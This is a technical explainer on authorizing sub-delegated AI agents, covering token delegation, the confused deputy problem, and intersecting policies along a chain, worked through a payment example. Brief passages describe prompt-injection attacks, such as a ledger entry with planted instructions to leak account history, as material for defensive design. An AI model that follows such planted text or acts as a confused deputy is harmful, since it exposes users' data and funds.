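# What a sub-delegated AI agent may do: intersecting policies along a delegation chain, at execution time or at grant time

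## What is a delegation chain, and what has to be decided about it?

A delegation chain is the series of grants through which authority passes from a person or an organisation to whatever finally acts for them. In an office, for example, a company authorises a finance manager, who authorises a clerk, who instructs the bank. AI agents are programs that use a language model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out, and they also form delegation chains when they hand parts of their work to other agents. Suppose someone asks an agent to settle the month's invoices. That agent gives the payments to a second agent, which the person may not know exists, and the second agent calls a bank's payment service. Before any money moves, something has to establish what the second agent may do.

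### Principals, policies, grants and tokens

A principal is anyone or anything whose authority a system can state and check, such as a person, an organisation, an agent or a service. The glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines it as the entity that receives authorizations and therefore as "the unit of accountability". Accountability matters for agents because, if only the person counts as a principal, nobody can tell from the log which of that person's agents made a bad payment.

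*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the principals of an agent system into five layers: the human user, the operator who deploys the agent, the orchestrator agent that plans the work, the sub-agents, and the tools that carry out the final operations. Authority differs between layers and does not simply narrow from top to bottom. For example, the operator's policy may forbid something a user asks for, and the operator may connect tools that a particular user has no right to use. A straight chain is a useful simplification of real deployments, which also branch and merge.

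A policy is a set of rules about which actions a principal may take, on which resources, and under what conditions. In a grant, one principal passes some of its authority to another. For example, an employer may have a policy on how much its accounts staff can spend, and a staff member makes a grant by letting an agent spend part of that money. The agent usually holds the grant as a token, a digital credential that specifies what its holder may do, though token formats and their properties vary.

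A valid token alone doesn't show that an action is authorized. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorization, which establishes whether the sender may take this particular action for this person and this task. They add that a language model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal, which something outside the model has to approve or reject.

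A decision point determines whether to allow an action, and an enforcement point lets the action through or blocks it. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises the messages between them. The enforcement point sends a subject (the party requesting the action), an action, a resource and, optionally, context such as the time of day. The decision point returns true or false, and if it returns false, the enforcement point must block the request.

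Each such question has room for only one subject. For the decision to reflect a whole chain, the enforcement point has to put the other principals into the optional fields, and the decision point needs policies that use them. Tallam (2026) observes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing policy engines reduce a chain to one of its members, typically the most recent caller, and so discard the information that would show whether the chain confers the authority being used.

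### Impersonation and delegation

The easiest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it that person's own token. According to Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026), an attacker who takes over the agent then gets everything the token allows, and if the agent calls further agents, the whole trail shows only one identity. The practice is still common. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that agents often act in ways that outside services cannot distinguish from the user, for instance by operating a web browser.

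*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives the standard definitions of impersonation and delegation. It is part of the OAuth family of protocols, which people use to let one application use their account at another. When principal A impersonates principal B, A has B's rights within some defined context and, as far as the token's recipient can tell, A is B. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the recipient understands that A represents B. The issuer can restrict an impersonation token's scope or duration, but the token never identifies A.

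A delegation token therefore identifies the user in its subject field, `sub`, and the agent in its actor field, `act`. For a longer chain, the issuer nests one actor field inside another, with the current agent outermost and the earliest deepest. Red Hat's demonstration system uses the same nesting, but its sample tokens put the agent in `sub` and the user, Alice, in `act`. A service that followed the standard would treat Alice as acting for the agent.

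A larger discrepancy is in how the recipient uses the names. Jones and colleagues require the recipient to base its access decision only on the token's top-level contents and the current actor; earlier actors are listed only for information. Red Hat evaluates permissions at every level of the nesting and allows only what every level permits. Under the first rule, a token can list everyone in the chain without any of the intermediate agents' limits affecting the decision. Delegation, in the sense of naming both parties, therefore doesn't settle what the chain as a whole permits.

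### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of what goes wrong when a program acts for someone else. It tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers had also made the compiler collect usage statistics in a file named (SYSX)STAT, so they gave it a licence to write files in its home directory, SYSX.

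The billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned the name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse every file in SYSX, because someone with proper access might want output there. It also cannot refuse only (SYSX)BILL, because other files are sensitive too and the list would need changing whenever a new one appeared. He argues that the compiler ran with authority "stemming from two sources", the customer and the licence, and could not indicate which it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon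 needed more than two. Hardy's own solution was the capability, a reference that both designates a file and confers the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing file could not direct output there.

An AI agent with broad access of its own is in the compiler's position. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition formally: the agent has permission for a resource, the user does not, and the agent uses the resource at the user's request. In the paper's example, an employee who cannot open the personnel database asks the agent for everybody's salaries. The agent can open the database because it needs it for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it is a confused deputy.

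A chain repeats this problem at every link, since each agent may hold its own authority and takes requests from the one before. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent without permission asking one that has it, and the receiving agent treating the request as sanctioned. Language models are particularly prone to this because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. The requesting agent does not have to be hostile. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) studies a pattern in which a low-privilege agent retrieves untrusted content, summarises it and forwards it to an agent with more power. An attacker may only need to put text where a retrieval agent will find it, whereas Hardy's customer had to know the name of the billing file.

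Tallam argues that limiting each agent to the authority common to its whole chain removes the problem by construction. This limit would have protected Tymshare's billing records, because the customer had no right to write to them. It would presumably also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because customers weren't supposed to write to the statistics file either.

### Dana, the planner and the payment agent

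Most of the difficulties appear in a small example. Dana pays suppliers for a company. She lets a planning agent make some of the payments, and the planning agent authorises a payment agent.

| Principal | Source of its authority | Suppliers | Most per payment | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Company policy | S1 to S5 | $10,000 | No end time |
| Planning agent | Grant from Dana | S1 to S3 | $2,000 | 17:00 |
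| Payment agent | Grant from the planning agent | S2 and S4 | $3,000 | 18:00 |

May the payment agent pay S4 at all, send S2 $2,500, or send S2 $1,500 at half past five? The bottom row on its own permits all three, so a payment service that receives only the most recent grant has no reason to refuse any of them.

Arguably, the planning agent should never have been able to make this grant. Some systems require attenuation from the start, meaning that an agent can pass on no more authority than it holds. *DelegateGuard* (2026) creates a child grant only if its purpose, data labels, operations and destinations are no wider than the parent's and its remaining delegation depth is lower. For example, if an orchestrator may send a contract summary only to the user or to internal systems, the system rejects a grant that would let a formatting agent send it to an outside address, before that agent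 receives any work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes the stricter rule that an agent pass on only the authority the particular sub-task requires.

A check like *DelegateGuard*'s would refuse the planning agent's grant as written. The Dana example assumes that the system accepted the grant and must now interpret it. An agent can easily write such a grant, for instance when it can't readily check its own limits.

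### When the rules stop changing, and when a system combines them

Describing permissions as static or dynamic, as people often do, merges two separate questions. The first is when the rules become fixed for the chain. The company may go on editing them, or the grant may preserve them as they stood when Dana made it. The second is when a system evaluates the rules from all the links together. Three arrangements follow.

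When both the rules and the evaluation are live, the decision point checks everyone's current policies each time the agent attempts an action. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes this approach when it calls delegation chains "runtime artifacts" under continuous evaluation. Red Hat's demonstration also takes this approach: a policy engine holds the users' access rights and the agents' permitted scopes and compares them on each request. However, its sample tokens carry a copy of Alice's departments. An engine that read her departments from the token would be using rules from when the token was issued, even if it compared them live.

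Tallam's architecture fixes the rules when authority is delegated and evaluates them when an agent acts. Each link in the chain records what the principal could do at the time of delegation. When the last agent attempts an action, the system discards anything that has expired, intersects the recorded sets, and checks the action against the result. Tallam keeps the old records deliberately, on the grounds that a delegation should be judged by what the delegator could legitimately confer at the time, regardless of what the delegator has gained or lost since.

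In the remaining arrangement, the issuer combines all the policies in advance and writes the result into a token. The service at the end of the chain checks only that the token is genuine, unexpired and wide enough for the request. Jones and colleagues describe an OAuth access token in this way, as representing "a delegated authorization decision". They also treat the exchange of one token for another as a one-time event, so nobody should expect the new token to change if the original is later extended. Whether revoking the original also revokes the new one depends on the implementation.

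There is no fourth arrangement with live rules and an advance result, because combining the rules in advance fixes them.

Suppose the payment agent tries to send S2 $1,500 at 16:00, a payment that every row of Dana's table covers. At 15:00, the company might have cut Dana's own limit to $1,000. Or, if Dana's grant also required the supplier to be on the company's approved list, the company might have taken S2 off that list at 15:00.

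| Arrangement | Dana's limit falls to $1,000 | S2 leaves the approved list |
|---|---|---|
| Live rules, evaluated live | Refuse | Refuse |
| Fixed rules, evaluated live | Allow | Refuse |
| Fixed result, looked up | Allow | Allow |

The terms "static" and "dynamic" obscure the case in the middle row. The system applies the old rule about approved suppliers to today's list, but it uses Dana's old limit because that figure is part of the rules themselves. The result depends heavily on how people word the grant. If Dana's record had referred to "Dana's current limit" instead of $10,000, the middle row would read "Refuse" twice.

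Below, "execution-time evaluation" refers to the top row, where the system computes what an agent may do from current policies when the agent attempts an action. "Grant-time sealing" refers to the other two rows, since in both, something is fixed when a principal issues the grant, usually inside a signed token.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, distinguish an agent's delegated ceiling, *D*, from its effective permissions, *E*(*t*). *D* is the most the agent could ever do under the grants that reached it, and *E*(*t*) is what it may do at time *t*. Their only basic constraint is that *E*(*t*) never exceeds *D*. In their example, a user delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C, which calls a protected tool. An attacker then compromises A. The credentials of B and C are still valid and C's ceiling has not changed, so a system that checks only C's identity, grant and request could allow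 the call. Whether it should allow the call depends on *E*(*t*), which no token issued before the attack can contain.

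## Why intersect the policies, and what does the result allow?

The intersection rule allows an action only if every policy and every grant along the chain allows it. To state this exactly, treat a policy as the set of all the actions it allows. Let *P*₀ be the set that company policy allows Dana, *P*₁ the set that Dana's grant allows the planning agent, and so on, with one set for each hop, meaning each step at which authority passes to a new principal. The agent at hop *n* may do whatever lies in all of these sets:

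*E*ₙ = *P*₀ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

The sign ∩ means the members two sets share. If an agent also has a standing policy, such as a rule from its operator, that policy is part of the intersection too. The formula is the same whether the system uses the current version of each *P* or the version recorded at grant time.

### What the payment agent may do

In Dana's case, an action is a payment to some supplier, of some amount, at some time. Each policy restricts the supplier, amount and time separately, so the system can intersect the policies one field at a time.

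| Field | Company policy for Dana | Dana's grant | Planning agent's grant | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | S1 to S5 | S1 to S3 | S2 and S4 | S2 |
| Most per payment | $10,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Until | No end time | 17:00 | 18:00 | 17:00 |

The payment agent may pay only S2, up to $2,000 at a time, until 17:00. It may not pay S4, because Dana never let the planning agent pay S4. It may not send S2 $2,500 in one payment. It may send S2 $1,500 at 16:00, but not at 17:30.

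No single policy gives this result. The amount and the time come from Dana's grant, which also excludes S4, while the planning agent's grant excludes S1 and S3. Applying only the strictest grant would fail because neither grant is stricter in every field.

Intersecting policies field by field is safe only when the fields are independent. Suppose Dana had allowed up to $5,000 for S1 but only $500 for S2. A system that stored this as "S1 and S2, up to $5,000" would let $5,000 go to S2. To enforce both limits, the system would have to keep two entries and intersect each with the next grant.

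If every principal attenuates properly, each grant lies within the one before it, and the intersection of them all is the last grant. Intersecting the policies changes the result when a grant exceeds the one before it, as the planning agent's does, or when a principal further up the chain has lost authority since making a grant.

### Why authority cannot grow along the chain

Every action in *E*ₙ is also in all the earlier sets, from *E*₀ on. The proof is by induction. At hop 0 there are no earlier sets, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds up to hop *k*. By definition, *E*ₖ₊₁ = *E*ₖ ∩ *P*ₖ₊₁, so every action in *E*ₖ₊₁ is also in *E*ₖ, and therefore in all the earlier sets. The claim then holds at hop *k* + 1, and so for a chain of any length.

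The proof holds for any *P*ₖ₊₁. Even if the planning agent granted the right to pay anyone any amount, the payment agent would have exactly the rights the planning agent had.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves a similar result for agent skills, such as a research skill that calls a web-search skill. Its proof by induction relies on each child receiving a subset of its parent's capabilities. This condition fails if the system accepts even one grant that exceeds the parent's capabilities. The intersection proof doesn't need the condition, so it still holds for Dana's chain.

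The mathematics is trivial, and a real system is much more likely to fail because one of its assumptions is false. One assumption is that the intersection includes every set. This matters because leaving one out can only make the result larger. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports a case from a production platform where a gateway was supposed to tie each session to one workspace. When that step failed, the gateway silently fell back to a global login, and later requests reached resources outside the workspace. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail instead.

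The system must also be able to trust the delegation chain and whatever calculates the intersection. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, assumes that an attacker cannot compromise the decision point, the enforcement point or the keys, and cannot forge signatures. The infrastructure, never the agent, narrows the authority, and it refuses the action if any authority is missing or cannot be verified.

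The result also assumes that agents cannot bypass the check. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) makes this explicit in a proof that covers what agents actually do as well as what they may do. The proof requires that authority narrows at each delegation, that protected effects come only from actions the system has admitted, and that each admission check actually succeeded. It follows that every effect falls within at least one of the original grants. If a person has made several grants, the agents' total reach is therefore bounded by the union of those grants, which may be more than the person had in mind when making any one of them.

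The result applies to positions in the chain at one moment, so an agent's permissions can still grow over time. If the company cuts Dana's limit to $1,000 at 15:00 and restores it at 15:30, a system that reads current policies will raise the payment agent's limit back to $2,000.

### Limits, prohibitions and order

Intersecting lists of suppliers leaves only the suppliers on every list. A $2,000 limit allows any amount up to $2,000, so intersecting it with a $3,000 limit leaves the amounts up to $2,000. The lowest limit therefore applies, and so does the earliest end time. This is enough for limits on individual payments, but a limit on total spending shared by several agents also requires a running count.

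Prohibitions accumulate along the chain. If Dana forbids payments to newly opened accounts and the planning agent forbids payments abroad, the payment agent must respect both. This is still the intersection rule, because an action avoids every prohibition exactly when it lies in every allowed set. In *Mandato* (2026), a system of signed mandates for agents, a sub-mandate can narrow its parent's scope, shorten its validity period and add conditions, but it cannot loosen any of them. An action that needs human confirmation under the parent mandate therefore still needs it under the sub-mandate.

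Muruaga puts these operations into one definition. A scope *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*) consists of permitted resources, permitted action types, permitted data classifications and prohibited combinations of action types. The "meet" of two scopes, written ⊓, is

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

where ∪ stands for the union, everything that is in either set. At each hop, the system takes the meet of the previous principal's scope and the scope of the new agent's role. Two invented scopes for an accounts department show the effect.

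| Component | First scope | Second scope | Meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Ledger, payment service, mailbox | Ledger, payment service | Ledger, payment service |
| Action types | Read, edit, pay, send | Read, edit, pay | Read, edit, pay |
| Data | Internal, confidential | Internal | Internal |
| Prohibited pairs | Read with send | Edit with pay | Read with send; edit with pay |

The prohibited pairs rule out combinations of actions that a list of allowed actions would permit. An agent may have good reason to edit a supplier's bank details or to pay a supplier, but a company may not want one session to do both. The ban on reading and then sending has no effect in the last column, because sending is no longer possible there.

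The meet is associative, commutative and idempotent, because intersection, union and minimum all are. Associative means that grouping doesn't matter, so a system can combine the policies as each grant arrives or all together at the end. Commutative means that order doesn't matter. Idempotent means that combining a scope with itself changes nothing, so if the same company policy covers Dana and both agents, the system can safely include it three times.

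Running totals do not work this way, because counting the same expense twice changes the total. Muruaga therefore keeps cumulative quantities outside the meet, in a separate budget with ceilings on quantities such as delegation depth, computing cost and "blast radius", a score for how much damage an agent could do through a resource. The proof that a sub-agent's reach never exceeds its parent's depends on the sub-agent inheriting what the parent has already used. For example, a parent with a ceiling of 0.8 that has used 0.5 can no longer touch a resource rated 0.4, but a sub-agent with a ceiling of 0.7 could touch it if its own count started at zero.

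Muruaga also states that restrictions only accumulate and that no downstream principal can remove one. However, the system can drop a prohibited pair if the person who starts the session declares a task that explicitly needs both halves. It fixes these overrides before the session begins, so the agent cannot add any. But a carelessly broad task description could remove a protection for the whole chain.

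Intersecting policies requires a system to determine which scope is narrower. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that this comparison depends on what the scopes mean, so somebody has to define the rules by which a machine can determine, for example, that reading one customer's case is narrower than reading all support records.

### "Speaks for" and acting for someone

Surapani and colleagues caution that narrowing an AI agent's authority at each hop is a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a settled consensus. In computer security more broadly, the idea is over thirty years old.

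*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents a logic for working out who is behind a request that has passed through several machines. Its central relation is "speaks for": principal A speaks for principal B if, whenever A says something, others may proceed as though B had said it. A terminal, for example, speaks for the user logged in at it. The formal definition uses a compound principal, A ∧ B, which says only what A and B both say. A speaks for B exactly when A = A ∧ B, meaning that B says everything A says. The operation ∧ is associative, commutative and idempotent, like Muruaga's meet.

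Speaking for someone in this sense gives the speaker all of that person's authority. The logic has another compound principal for ordinary delegation, "B for A", which means B acting on A's behalf. A has to declare the delegation and B has to accept it. A conclusion expires as soon as any statement it depends on expires, which is the minimum rule for end times.

The last principal in Dana's chain would be "payment agent for (planning agent for Dana)", and the brackets matter. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) showed that "C for (B for A)" implies "(C for B) for A", but not the reverse. In the second form, C need not have checked any evidence that A delegated to B. Order therefore matters when establishing who acts for whom, but not when the system combines their permissions.

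Neither paper concludes that "B for A" has the intersection of A's and B's rights. Whoever controls a file decides what such a compound principal may do through the file's access list. Abadi and colleagues give an example that fits the intersection rule, in which a server refuses to let a known malicious workstation read a user's files, although the user could read them. In their counterexample, a server may let a trusted machine read a program that the user may only run, because the machine will run it without showing it to the user. They conclude that what delegation means is "a matter of policy or convention", and the intersection rule is a cautious example of such a convention.

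Howell and Kotz (2000), in *A Formal Semantics for SPKI*, derived the intersection by adding restrictions to the logic, so that one principal speaks for another regarding a particular set of statements. Suppose the payment agent speaks for the planning agent regarding set *S*, and the planning agent speaks for Dana regarding set *T*. Anyone who speaks regarding a set also speaks regarding any part of it, so both links hold for *S* ∩ *T*. Links that hold for the same set can be chained, so the payment agent speaks for Dana regarding *S* ∩ *T*. Howell and Kotz add that it might also speak for her regarding statements outside that set, for instance if Dana had also given it a direct grant.

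### Reducing two SPKI certificates

They were formalising the Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI), an experimental internet standard that Lampson helped to design. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999) sets out a procedure for reducing a chain of certificates to a single result. After checking the signatures, the verifier turns each certificate into a "5-tuple", a record with five fields, and merges neighbouring records. Dana's and the planning agent's grants would reduce as follows.

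| Field | Dana's certificate | Planning agent's certificate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Dana's key | Planning agent's key | Dana's key |
| Subject | Planning agent's key | Payment agent's key | Payment agent's key |
| May delegate further | Yes | No | No |
| Authorization | Pay S1 to S3, up to $2,000 | Pay S2 or S4, up to $3,000 | Pay S2, up to $2,000 |
| Valid until | 17:00 | 18:00 | 17:00 |

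Two certificates can be merged only if the subject of the first is the issuer of the second, the first permits further delegation, and their authorizations and dates overlap. If Dana had answered "no" in the third row, the planning agent's certificate would pass on none of her authority, however narrow its terms. If the planning agent had listed only S4, the authorizations would not overlap and the merger would produce no result.

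One more reduction applies company policy. The payment service treats the entry for Dana on its own access list as a record whose issuer is "Self" and merges it with the result above. The outcome is still S2, $2,000, 17:00. The planning agent no longer appears in the final record, so anyone who wants to know later how the payment agent got its authority has to keep the original certificates.

SPKI treats a missing restriction as permission. If one authorization names a file server and the next names the same server and a directory, their intersection is the longer one, because the shorter one doesn't restrict directories. A planning agent that omitted the amount would therefore pass on Dana's $2,000 limit unchanged.

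Some intersections have no compact form. Howell and Kotz show that the overlap between a numeric range and a string-prefix rule can be a set that SPKI's notation cannot express. They suggest treating such an overlap as empty, which is safe but may block a request that both certificates allow.

### Three alternatives

A system could instead apply only the acting agent's policy, only the user's policy, or the union of everyone's policies. Dana's case shows how these options differ if the payment agent also works for another department. In that version, its operator's standing policy lets it pay S2, S4 and S6, up to $3,000 until 18:00, and write to its own activity log. Dana has no right to pay S6 or to access the log.

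| Action at 16:00 | Intersection | Agent's policy only | Dana's policy only | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay S2 $1,500 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Pay S4 $1,500 | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Pay S5 $9,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Pay S6 $500 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Write to the agent's log | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

Applying only the agent's policy makes it a confused deputy: Dana's request gets S6 paid, which Dana could not have done herself.

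Applying only Dana's policy prevents that, but it gives every agent in the chain all of Dana's permissions. The $9,000 payment to S5 goes through even though neither grant covers it, and anyone who manipulates the payment agent can spend up to Dana's own limit. In *Authorization Propagation*, Tallam argues that the user's authorization should be necessary but not sufficient for anything an agent does on the user's behalf. Tallam also objects that an agent limited to its own identity may be unable to finish the job. That objection applies to the intersection too, whenever the agent's standing policy is one of the sets. Operators have to make that policy wide enough for every user the agent serves and rely on the other sets to narrow it for each one.

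The union of the policies allows all five actions. If a union were used, each delegation would add authority, and a person could gain a right just by finding an agent that had it.

Each of these alternatives allows everything the intersection allows, because an action that is in every set is also in each set and in their union. Compared with them, the intersection can only err by refusing too much, as it does in the last row. The agent should keep a log, just as Tymshare's compiler should have kept its statistics, and Dana's lack of access to the log is no reason to stop it.

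Lampson and colleagues allowed for such cases. One of their examples is a database system that combines its own authority with the user's to open the files where it stores the data. Accepting a delegation adds the receiving program's authority to the sender's, so they required the program to accept explicitly and warned that it "should not do this accidentally". If an agent needs more than its chain allows, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends a new grant from an independent authority that can give one. If the payment agent does need to pay S4, Dana can authorise that herself.

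## How does a system compute the intersection at execution time?

At execution time the system has one request to decide, so it never needs to work out *E*ₙ, the full set of actions open to the last agent. It only needs to know whether this request is in the set. By the definition of an intersection,

*a* ∈ *P*₀ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ exactly when *a* ∈ *P*ᵢ for every *i* from 0 to *n*

A chain with *n* grants therefore needs *n* + 1 yes-or-no answers. Each policy can stay in its own database and its own language, as long as some program can evaluate it for a concrete request. Howell and Kotz found that SPKI cannot express some overlaps between rules, but this difficulty does not arise here because a program can easily test one value against both rules.

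### One payment, step by step

Suppose the payment agent tries to send S2 $1,500 at 16:00. The enforcement point first authenticates the caller. A token alone is weak evidence of who is calling, because anyone who copies it can present it. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, binds each token to a cryptographic key. The harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, signs a proof for every request with this key and never gives the key to the model.

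The usual standard for such proofs, DPoP, covers a request's method and web address but not its body, which would normally contain a payment's amount and recipient. Silverlock therefore has the harness freeze the complete request before the check and then execute exactly that version, so that an agent can't get approval for $1,500 and send $15,000.

Next, the decision point must recover the delegation chain from a record the agents cannot alter, such as a set of signed grants or a database that the platform updates whenever one principal authorises another. It cannot rely on the payment agent's own account of who sent it, because an attacker who can plant text in the agent's inputs can influence that account.

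The decision point then fetches the current version of each policy in the chain and checks the request against it. The table also includes a request to pay S4.

| Policy in force at 16:00 | Pay S2 $1,500 | Pay S4 $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy for Dana | Allow | Allow |
| Dana's grant to the planning agent | Allow | Refuse |
| Planning agent's grant to the payment agent | Allow | Allow |
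| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

The decision point can stop at the first refusal, because no later policy can reverse it. Evaluating the remaining policies anyway gives a fuller log, which helps when two policies need changing.

Finally, the system logs the decision and the reason for it. Because it checked each policy separately, it can record that Dana's grant does not cover S4. If it had merged the three policies beforehand and kept only the result, it could record that S4 was not on the list, but not whose policy excluded it. Silverlock's log entries identify the task, the principal who started it, the current actor, the component that enforced the decision, the operation, its scope and destination, and the result. They also distinguish reading data from changing it.

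How well a system can compute the intersection depends on where the enforcement point is. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions, from a guard next to the model to a check inside the service that performs the action. A check near the model can take account of the task and the earlier steps, but an agent may bypass it. A check at the service is much harder to avoid, but the service can often identify only the credential's holder. For example, a bank that receives the payment agent's token cannot evaluate Dana's grant unless the token or a shared record links back to it. The survey recommends combining several positions.

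### Three designs for AI agents

Red Hat's demonstration is the simplest. Its policy engine, Open Policy Agent, lets an agent open a document only if the document's department is on both the user's list and the agent's. For example, the user Bob belongs to Finance and Admin, and the agent summarizer-tech covers Finance and Engineering, so the agent can open only Finance documents for Bob.

| Document | Bob himself | Bob through summarizer-tech |
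|---|---|---|
| Engineering Roadmap | No | No |
| Q4 Financial Report | Yes | Yes |
| Admin Policies | Yes | No |
| HR Guidelines | No | No |
| All-Hands Summary (public) | Yes | Yes |

Bob's access falls from three of the five documents to two. The agent's Engineering access doesn't help him, because he has none. Longer chains narrow access further. Alice belongs to Engineering and Finance. If she uses summarizer-tech and it calls reviewer-ops, which covers Engineering and Admin, only Engineering access is left.

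The agents in this system contain no authorization code and carry no tokens. An administrator can deploy the same agent twice, once for HR and once for Finance and Engineering, by changing only its entry in the policy. However, the formula doesn't account for what Bob asked the agent to do. If he asks for a summary of one financial report, the agent is allowed to open every document that requires Finance. In terms of Dana's example, the demonstration intersects the standing policies but leaves out the grant.

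In Silverlock's model, someone writes a template for each kind of task, listing what it needs. When a run begins, the system intersects the template with the authority of the person or system that started the run and the authority of the agent service. It then applies the resource owners' policies to set a ceiling on what the run may do. The system checks every action against that ceiling and against a record of what the run has already touched.

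This second check can block something the ceiling allows. In Silverlock's example, a nightly agent collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. It may also open support cases with the processor. Policy classifies the report as protected, so before the harness releases it to the model, the system withdraws access to the processor and its support desk for the rest of the run. Such restrictions can be added during a run but not lifted. One ledger entry contains planted instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, and the harness refuses the call, which it would have allowed before access was withdrawn.

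The ceiling doesn't change when policies change later, so the model is only partly an execution-time design. The model limits the consequences by keeping runs short, ten minutes in the example. All the work in a run shares one ceiling, so the model does not by itself give a sub-agent less authority than the agent that called it.

*Overlaying Governance*, by two researchers at Huawei, stores delegation as links in a graph. It builds on relationship-based access control, in which permissions follow from recorded relations such as "Bob is a viewer of this folder". An agent may view the folder if it belongs to two sets at the moment of the request:

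- agents with an active session in the part of the organisation that the folder belongs to
- agents that a chain of live delegations connects to a person who may view the folder

For example, suppose Bob delegates to an agent for an hour, and the agent opens a session in the engineering department. The agent can view Bob's engineering folder until the hour ends, someone closes the session, or Bob loses access. Nobody has to reissue anything, because the next query finds no path to the folder. The existing rules for people don't change. In the paper's tests, the median check took under 7 milliseconds.

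The paper proves that an agent gets access only if some person has the permission, a live chain runs from that person to the agent, and the agent has a suitable session. This is weaker than the intersection rule because the conditions don't include the intermediate agents' own policies. If the system recorded Dana's chain as plain links, the payment agent could pay S5, because Dana can and the links connect Dana to the agent. To prevent this, someone would have to express the limits as conditions on the links or as narrower sessions.

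The proof also requires only one of the people an agent works for to be authorised. Suppose an agent works for both Bob and Carol, and its session covers a folder that only Carol may open. A query about whether the agent may open the folder returns yes, even if the agent is working on Bob's request. Shared agents would therefore need a separate identity for each user, or an extra check on whose request the agent is handling.

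### Java's version of the rule

Java applied the intersection rule to programs in the late 1990s. Web pages could include small Java programs, or applets, which ran on the visitor's computer alongside trusted library code. Java had to let applets call the libraries without letting them use the libraries to read private files, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

*Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2* (Gong and Schemers, 1998) describes Java's design. Java sorts code into protection domains, mainly by where it came from, and a policy gives each domain its permissions. The call stack, which lists the procedures that have started but not finished, already records the chain. When code attempts a sensitive operation, the `checkPermission` method goes through the stack from the newest caller to the oldest and blocks the operation if any caller's domain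 lacks the permission. Each check uses the policy in force at that moment, according to Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture*.

Sometimes trusted code needs to do something its caller isn't allowed to do. Fournet and Gordon (2002), in *Stack Inspection*, give the example of a screen-output function that writes to a log file to help with performance problems. When an applet calls the function, the ordinary rule blocks the log entry, which is the same problem as with the Tymshare compiler's statistics. In Java, code can use `doPrivileged` to take responsibility for an operation, regardless of its caller. The stack search then stops when it reaches that code.

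Two of Fournet and Gordon's examples show the difference. An applet without permission to read files calls two trusted functions. One displays any file the caller names, and the other returns the operating system's version, which is stored in a file but is harmless.

| Caller checked | Display the file "secrets" | Return the system version |
|---|---|---|
| File-reading function | Has permission, continue | Has permission, continue |
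| Function the applet called | Has permission, continue | Has permission and is privileged, allow |
| Applet | Lacks permission, refuse | Not checked |

If callers are numbered from 1 (the oldest) to *m* (the newest) and caller *k* is privileged, the operation needs to lie only in *P*ₖ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₘ, so the system ignores the permissions of callers before *k*. The privileged code and anything it calls still need the permission themselves, so the privileged code cannot pass its privilege on to less trusted code. A variant lets code assert only some of its permissions, so a logging function can claim only the right to write its log.

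The override is safe only if the code that invokes it controls what it is used for. The version function always reads the same file. If it accepted a file name from the applet, it would be a confused deputy, and the applet could use it to read files that the applet has no right to read. An agent platform could use the same kind of override to let the payment agent write to its own log even if Dana lacks that right, provided that Dana's request can't choose the file.

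### Checking at the end or carrying the result forward

Java's designers considered two ways to compute the intersection. Under lazy evaluation, the system searches the call stack only when code attempts a sensitive operation. Under eager evaluation, it updates the set of effective permissions every time execution enters or leaves a protection domain, so the check itself is a quick lookup. According to Oracle's account, they chose lazy evaluation because calls between domains are far more frequent than permission checks, so most of the updates would be wasted.

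*Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) presents an eager version called security-passing style, which rewrites a program so that every procedure receives an extra argument containing the security state so far. The state stays small because neither the order of the principals nor any repetition affects the outcome. Fournet and Gordon later showed that eager and lazy evaluation correspond exactly.

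That equivalence holds in a model where each piece of code keeps the same permissions throughout. If an administrator changes a policy between a call and the check, the lazy method uses the new policy, while the eager method has already used the old one.

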